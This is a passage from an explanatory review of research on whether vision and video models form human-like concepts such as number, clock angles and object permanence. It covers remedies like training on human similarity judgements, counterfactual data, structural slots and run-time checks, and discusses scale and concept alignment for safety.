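Language models instead have trouble with visual properties. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from LLaMA3-70B to predict people's odd-one-out choices. Accuracy stayed below the human ceiling of 67.67%, and the representations differed from human judgements on dimensions that depend on vision.

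*Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) tested abstraction more directly, using tasks that had shown how people perceive regularity in shapes. In some of the situations tested, large networks trained on rich data showed the same preferences as people, even though they had no built-in symbols for geometric concepts. This supports the view that human-like abstractions can emerge from training.

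### Why similar representations can lead to different errors

Two systems can agree almost perfectly about which things are similar and still make different mistakes. Suppose system A represents animals by species and by number of extra legs, while system B represents only species. The table shows the distances between three pictures in each system.

| Pair of pictures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
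| Normal dog and five-legged dog | 1 | 0 |
| Normal dog and chicken | 10 | 10 |
| Five-legged dog and chicken | 10.05 | 10 |

The correlation between the two sets of distances is above 0.999, and in both systems each dog's nearest neighbour is the other dog. But system B cannot distinguish a four-legged dog from a five-legged one. Similarity scores mostly reflect the large differences between objects, so they can miss the one small difference on which a counting error may depend.

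Systems with identical representations can also use them differently. Asked how many legs an animal in a picture has, one system might base its answer on the legs shown, while another identifies the species and gives its usual number. Tests of similarity also mostly use ordinary pictures, in which species and number of legs go together. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point about causation that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still imply different outcomes when someone intervenes.

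### Observations that would separate the three views

Suppose a model draws or reports the wrong number of legs. The table shows what each view predicts researchers will find if they look inside the model for a variable that represents number.

| Test | Only surface statistics | Human-like but unused | Real but unlike ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to tell four legs from five, then try it on cups | It fails | It works without further training | It works only for some things, in groups people would not choose |
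| Edit the activity to raise the number by one | The picture becomes distorted, or only familiar cases change | One well-formed part appears, whatever the object | The picture changes in a regular way, but not by one part |
| Train the model on a few examples of a new counting task | Earlier training gives little advantage | It learns quickly and can count new kinds of object | It learns quickly only if the task fits its own groups |

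If the concept were fractured, probes for legs and for cups would each work, but they would read different variables, and editing one variable would leave the other unchanged.

A network that fails the first test may still have the abstraction, because it can store a variable in a form that a linear probe can't read. In models made of several components, researchers also have to repeat the tests at each stage. Vegner and colleagues point out that one component may have a suitable representation that a later component can't use.

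The tests should include pictures on which the model fails, because those are the cases in dispute. For an image generator, the editing test could follow Chen and colleagues' method for depth. Researchers would look for a variable for number, raise it by one, and check whether a man's hand and an ape's hand each gain exactly one finger and a box of eggs gains exactly one egg.

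## What research would close the gap?

A network that lacks a variable for number needs different training or a different design, but one that has the variable and doesn't use it may need only a better prompt or a check on its answers. Researchers seldom know which fault they are dealing with, so they are trying to train models on human judgements, change the training data, build structure into the models, and check the output before anyone relies on it. A fifth line of work is better measurement, which is needed to tell whether the other four succeed.

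### Training on human judgements

In a standard vision transformer, the representations of lizards lie close to those of some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. People group lizards with other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used human choices to correct such arrangements. Their method has three stages:

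1. *Make a teacher.* They took a large vision model and 4.7 million choices in which 12,340 people had picked the odd one out of three photographed objects. They then adjusted the model's representations until the similarities between them predicted those choices.
2. *Label new pictures.* They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher estimated how likely people would be to pick each picture.
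3. *Train students.* They trained other vision models until their similarities gave the same probabilities.

The adjustment in the first stage replaces each picture's list of numbers *x* with Wx + b, where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every picture. If s_ij is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* after the adjustment, the probability that picture *k* is the odd one out is

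p(k) = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk))

Suppose the similarity is 2 for a lizard and a fish, 1 for the lizard and a fern, and 0 for the fish and the fern. The fern then has a 67% chance of being the odd one out, the fish 24% and the lizard 9%. Because the students learn from probabilities rather than single choices, they also learn where people tend to disagree.

The table shows how often the students made the same choice as most people. Guessing would give 33%.

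| Comparison | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three similar things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

When comparing broadly different things, the student models score higher than people's rate of agreement with one another. This doesn't make them better judges than people, because the correct answer is defined as the majority's choice, and a model that always predicts that choice will be right more often than individual people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the student models, so learning from text as well as images had not given it the same structure.

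The training also helped with other tasks. When the students classified pictures from a single labelled example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These results concern the relationships between whole objects, not their number or parts. The human choices covered 1,854 objects with one photograph of each, so no participant compared a four-legged dog with a five-legged one. The training also tends to move pictures from the same category closer together, which might make a network less sensitive to an extra leg. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and higher-order relations. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses context.

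### Changing the training data

If an animal's species always predicts how many legs or ears it has, a network can give the right number without counting. Researchers can remove this shortcut by adding counterfactual images to the training data, such as rabbits with four ears, labeled with the number shown. The species then no longer predicts the number, and the network can reduce its errors only by using something else in the picture.

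A network trained on altered animals might learn what a fifth leg looks like instead of learning to count. Doshi and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested networks trained on randomly changed textures. The networks' shape bias had risen, but they were little better at using the arrangement of parts. A good test would train a network on animals and then ask it to count the legs on chairs.

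Researchers could also give networks visual experience more like a child's, though the evidence for this approach is limited so far. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to be closer to what people encounter in daily life, had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgements. But a child sees objects move, disappear and come back, and picks them up, and photographs can't provide that experience.

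Video can supply some of that experience. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that generate animated scenes based partly on experiments with infants. The first half of each five-second clip sets up a situation, and the second half shows the outcome. In one scene, a ball lies under one of three cups on a turntable. After the turntable rotates, the cup hiding the ball has to lift. The programs vary colours and lighting, as well as features that change the outcome, such as the size of a hole relative to a ball.

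Zhang and colleagues trained Cosmos3-Nano, an open video generator with 16 billion parameters, on 1.5 million of these clips. They called the result PWM-WROP and compared it with 13 other models on 300 new clips. Twenty people watched pairs of generated endings and chose the better one. The table shows ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where the average is 1,500.

| Model | Trained on these scenes | Rating | 95% interval |
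|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | No | 1,724 | 1,629–1,865 |
| MiniMax H3 | No | 1,724 | 1,645–1,838 |
| PWM-WROP | Yes | 1,680 | 1,604–1,782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | No | 1,650 | 1,554–1,752 |
| Grok Imagine | No | 1,457 | 1,363–1,555 |

PWM-WROP ranked first on still objects hidden by a moving screen and eighth on collisions. These rankings are rough because each type of scene had only 36 to 96 comparisons among all 14 models.

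It is unclear how much the training helped, because Zhang and colleagues left the original Cosmos3-Nano out of the comparison. Grok Imagine is the best of the other models that, like PWM-WROP, continue a clip from its last frame, but it also differs from PWM-WROP in design and the rest of its training.

The test clips also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips. Kang and colleagues found that models predicted familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly but failed outside the training range, so success on these clips is weak evidence that a model has a general concept of persistence. Training on clips with tunnels and screens and testing on clips with cups would be more informative.

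### Objects, programs and one-shot drawing

Researchers can design a network that has to represent each object separately. An object-centric network stores each object in its own slot, so the number of occupied slots gives a count, and changing one object need not affect the others. Explicit objects allowed a simple program to do far better than any image generator at drawing pictures for arithmetic, but the program was given those objects. A network has to determine what belongs in each slot, which can be ambiguous because a hand, for example, can be treated as one object or as five fingers.

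Brenden Lake and colleagues built in more structure in 2015 by representing a handwritten character as a short program that specifies the strokes and how they join. Their system could infer a program from a single example, then run it again with small variations to produce new versions of the character. In their visual Turing test, people tried to tell the system's drawings from human ones. Such a program makes the parts and their relations explicit, but it suits characters better than photographs, which aren't made of pen strokes.

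In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks without such programs could also draw new things from one example. Lake's participants had to copy each character accurately, which left little room for invention, so Boutin and colleagues used quick sketches of everyday things. They trained generators on 550 kinds of sketch, then gave them one example of each of 115 new kinds and had them draw variations.

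Two other networks scored the drawings for recognisability, which is the share that a classifier assigns to the right category, and originality, which is how far a drawing differs from the example. A model that copies the example scores high on recognisability and low on originality. The goal is to match people on both scores, not to maximise either. Diffusion models came closer to people than older types of generator, but a gap remained. People also relied on fewer and more localised features to recognise a sketch.

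Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, then changed the compressed representation in which the diffusion model works. The best single change was a training rule that pulls each drawing towards a typical example of its category. The resulting model was 0.04 from the human combination of scores, compared with 0.15 when the rule instead taught the network to separate the training categories. This model's most important regions also matched the ones people marked as important better than any other version's did. The researchers conclude that the gap in one-shot drawing is "almost closed".

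That conclusion depends on the two scores. Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring networks may not score drawings as people would, although the networks scored human and machine drawings in the same way. The scores also don't measure whether the parts are correct, so a bicycle with three wheels could score as both recognisable and original.

### An angle code for clocks

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* gives a generator the positions of a clock's hands directly. For a time of *h* hours and *m* minutes, the angles clockwise from 12 are

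hour hand = 30° × (h + m/60)

minute hand = 6° × m

At 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand at 210°. The system represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1°, which point in almost the same direction, have almost the same code. A small network converts each hand's code into an input that works like a word, and the system inserts both inputs into the prompt.

The researchers added this code to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open generator, and trained it on about 10,000 pictures of clocks. They then had it draw clocks showing 48 times, all on the quarter-hour. The table shows how often both hands were within 6° of the right position, according to two VLMs and a network built to read clocks.

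| Input | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Clock-reading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in words, no extra training | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Time in words, trained on the same clocks | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Angle as a plain number | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Angle as sine and cosine | 71.8% | 63.1% | 77.7% |

People who read a sample of the clocks made with the angle code found 75.3% of them correct, so the large improvement is real. The comparison also separates the effect of the code from the effect of the data, which few studies do, because training on the same clocks with the time in words brought no improvement. However, the training changed only a small set of added weights, not the part that interprets text. Two versions of OpenAI's image generator already draw requested times correctly from text, so an angle code is not the only solution.

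For 48 times that were not on the quarter-hour, the clock-reading network still judged 77.6% of the pictures correct, while GPT-5.6 judged 50.7% correct and Claude Opus 5 judged 46.7% correct. No people read these clocks, so the VLMs' lower figures could reflect errors in the pictures or the VLMs' own misreadings.

The same design worked for fractions of round objects, such as three-eighths of a pizza. The visible part was within 0.10 of the requested fraction in 89.5% of pictures, and in 88.8% of pictures of 14 kinds of object that were not in the training data. Four generators without the code scored about 20%, and the fractions they drew were almost uncorrelated with those requested.

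The fraction model applies the angle to new kinds of object, which is one mark of an abstraction. But the researchers trained the clock and fraction models separately, so no single variable for angle serves both tasks. The formula also calculates the angles before the network receives them, so the network learned to draw hands at given angles without learning what a time such as 2:35 means.

### A separate state for predicted events

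Video generators usually store what a scene looks like and how it is changing in the same internal numbers. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) adds eight slots for a V-JEPA-type model's forecast of how the scene will develop. The slots exchange information with the rest of the generator at every denoising step. An extra training objective pushes their contents towards a representation of what actually happened in the video.

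The largest reported gain on the corrected Physics-IQ benchmark is from 41.3 with ordinary training to 51.2 with the same training plus the slots. But the generator had already seen what happens in each test experiment, because the training videos showed the same recordings' experiments from the centre camera and the test used the left and right cameras. Training on other videos gave smaller gains, which the table shows for generators that received a single starting frame.

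| Generator | Parameters | Original | With slots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos v2.5 | 2 billion | 30.7 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
| WAN 2.2 | 5 billion | 27.7 | 29.2 | 1.5 |
| WAN 2.2 | 14 billion | 32.2 | 38.4 | 6.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16 billion | 30.2 | 36.0 | 5.8 |

Given more detailed prompts, Cosmos 3 Nano with slots scored 43.6, about the same as a related model with 64 billion parameters (42.7). The slots add less than half a per cent to the number of parameters. However, the versions with slots had also received extra training. The researchers tested the extra training without slots on the smaller WAN model, where it made little difference, but the slots also helped that generator least.

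To test whether the generators use the forecast, the researchers replaced it with zeros. Cosmos 3 Nano's score fell from 36.0 to 16.8, so it depends heavily on the forecast. The larger WAN model's score fell only from 38.4 to 35.9. It kept more than half of its improvement over its original score, and that part must come from something other than the forecast, such as the additional training.

All these scores are far below the maximum of 100. The slots also contain a general forecast rather than separate variables for mass, speed or force, so a higher score doesn't show that the generator has learned a physical law.

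### Checking answers at run time

A system can also correct mistakes after training by reasoning in steps, using tools or consulting a reference picture, but the benefit varies widely. Reasoning helped open VLMs only a little with CounterCount's altered pictures, while a reference drawing of the right dials helped image generators a great deal with clocks.

The forecast slots can also be used to check videos before they are finished. In one test, the researchers started ten videos from different random noise, compared their slots after ten of the 35 denoising steps, and finished only one. This took 125 steps instead of the 350 needed to finish all ten, and raised the score of Cosmos v2.5 from 33.7 to 38.4. Finishing all ten and choosing one with a separate scoring model gave 37.7.

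The method keeps the video whose slots have moved furthest from the original forecast, so it does not check whether the video obeys that forecast. The researchers support this choice with test results but give no physical argument for it. The method may simply favour videos in which more happens.

A system that needs such corrections may still have the concept, depending on what the correction supplies. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper understands multiplication, because they know when to multiply and what to write down. A generator that copies clock hands from a drawing doesn't show the same understanding, because whoever made the drawing had already worked out where the hands go. A VLM that points to each leg while a program counts the points is an intermediate case, because the VLM still has to recognise what is a leg.

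Where a count comes from doesn't matter to somebody who only wants the right number, but it does matter for predicting what the system will do in a new situation. This is because an outside check works only where somebody has arranged for it or the system runs it unprompted. In ChatGPT, for example, o4-mini often left its image tools unused. If a system used its counting tool without being told to, for legs, cups and eggs alike, it would be reasonable to say that the system as a whole has a concept of number, even though the network inside it might not.

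A second model used as a checker can also share the first one's weakness. VLMs miscount well-formed objects in generated pictures, so a generator that used a VLM to count the eggs in its pictures would sometimes replace a correct picture with a wrong one.

### Better measurement

Many of these results are hard to interpret because of how the researchers tested them. Four changes would help:

- *Fresh altered images.* Developers may train on pictures from a published benchmark, deliberately or not. New pictures avoid this, provided that nobody selects them because a particular model failed on them.
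- *Grading reasons.* Asking for the rule as well as the answer exposed the ConceptARC solutions that sorted colours by their code numbers. For counting, a model could mark each part it counted.
- *Human ceilings.* People should do the same task with similar limits on time and output, because a fifth of a second and two seconds gave very different results for altered animals.
- *Interventions on internals.* Replacing the forecast with zeros revealed a difference between two generators that their scores alone did not show.

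One experiment could combine all four. Researchers would train an open VLM on altered animals, then test it on new pictures of altered furniture and compare it with people. The model would have to mark the parts as it counted them. If it did well, the researchers would look for an internal variable that tracks the number, change it, and check whether the model's answers changed accordingly for both animals and furniture.

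Such tests cost more than automatic scoring. Zhang and colleagues used human judges because they consider VLMs unreliable on basic physical concepts, but they had only about 50 comparisons per model, too few to rank the four best models. Outside researchers also can't edit the internal activity of most commercial models, so the strongest evidence, which comes from such edits, is available mainly for less capable models.

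### The case for scale

All this work may be unnecessary if larger models with more general training stop making the errors anyway. Some errors have become much rarer without any published change aimed at them. The leading image generators now usually draw hands and short text correctly, and newer VLMs score much higher on VLMBias. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 also received the highest ratings in the object permanence test without training on its scenes.

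There is also evidence that different networks learn some of the same things as people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that most networks shared also best matched activity in the human visual system. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks of various designs and sizes can match human perception of shapes well. If people and networks converge because they receive similar visual input, more training on ordinary images might be enough to close the gap.

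But the shared dimensions may be too coarse to prevent these errors. Chen and Bonner found that they could reduce a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. So few dimensions can hardly include the number of legs, the angle of a clock hand and every other detail a picture might require. *MAME*, which used human feedback to find pictures that look alike to people, found that networks and people agreed well on high-level features but differed in early visual processing.

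Progress has also been uneven. Video generators still do badly at free fall, although it is common in training videos. When a commercial model improves, outsiders can't tell whether it improved because it was larger or because the developer added training data aimed at the error, such as a million correctly labelled clocks.

Applying the same remedy to models of several sizes could settle the question. If scale is enough, the remedy should help less as models grow. The forecast slots show no sign of this, since the two largest of the four generators gained the most. But the four come from only two families and are all small by commercial standards, so the pattern could change in larger models.

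Scale and the more specific remedies may also suit different errors. More examples help a generator draw hands, because hands almost always have five fingers. But adding photographs of ordinary chickens does not help a model count the legs of a three-legged one, because it strengthens the association between chickens and two legs.

### Does a safe system need human concepts?

Researchers sometimes use the term "concept alignment" for the goal of giving machines the concepts people use. The safety argument for it is that no instruction can list every case. A robot told to keep away from people must avoid a person lying on the floor, a child in a costume and a worker half hidden by a machine. If it has the concept of a person, it doesn't need a separate rule for each case.

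The opposing view is that a robot can be safe even if its concepts are quite different from people's, as long as it recognises unfamiliar cases and acts with caution. If it detects that a shape on the floor is unlike anything in its training, it can stop or ask for help without identifying the shape as a person. This approach would also avoid copying human faults. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgement contains contradictions and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

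The dispute is largely about whether a system can recognise the relevant unfamiliar cases without the relevant concept. Every new scene differs from the training data in some way, such as a new carpet or different light, and a robot that stopped for every difference would be useless. It has to tell which differences matter, which is what abstractions are for. VLMs often fail at this, and usually miss an animal's extra leg even when the altered animal appears beside the original.

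Other results suggest that detecting a problem can be easier than responding to it correctly. V-JEPA reliably identified physically impossible videos on one benchmark but did much worse on another. A simple classifier could detect the fifth leg in LLaVA-OneVision's internal activity when the model answered "four". A monitor could use such a signal to raise a warning, but the researchers had trained this classifier on labelled examples of extra legs, so they already knew what to look for.

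Training on human judgements may also help identify when a system's answers need caution. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly a model divided its probability among the three options in an odd-one-out task, and compared this with how long people took to choose. When the photographs showed broadly different things, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards, so the trained models tended to be less certain on choices that took people longer. But this evidence is limited to similarity judgements on photographs, and a model may still make mistakes on choices that people find easy.

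If a system can safely stop and call for help, as a warehouse robot usually can, reliable detection of unfamiliar cases could make up for many differences between its concepts and people's. But a car in fast traffic may cause an accident by stopping. A system that has to act at once needs to classify the case correctly, at least for the concepts on which people's safety depends.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, developers still need to find the concept of a person inside a capable network and make the system use it. If the hypothesis is wrong, they will have to rely more on caution, even though the system may lack the concepts it needs to detect when caution is necessary. In either case, tests should include pictures that show a person without the features a system is likely to use as a substitute for the concept, such as people lying down, and pictures that show those features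 without a person, such as upright moving machines. For each picture, testers should record whether the system classified it correctly and, if not, whether it gave any warning.
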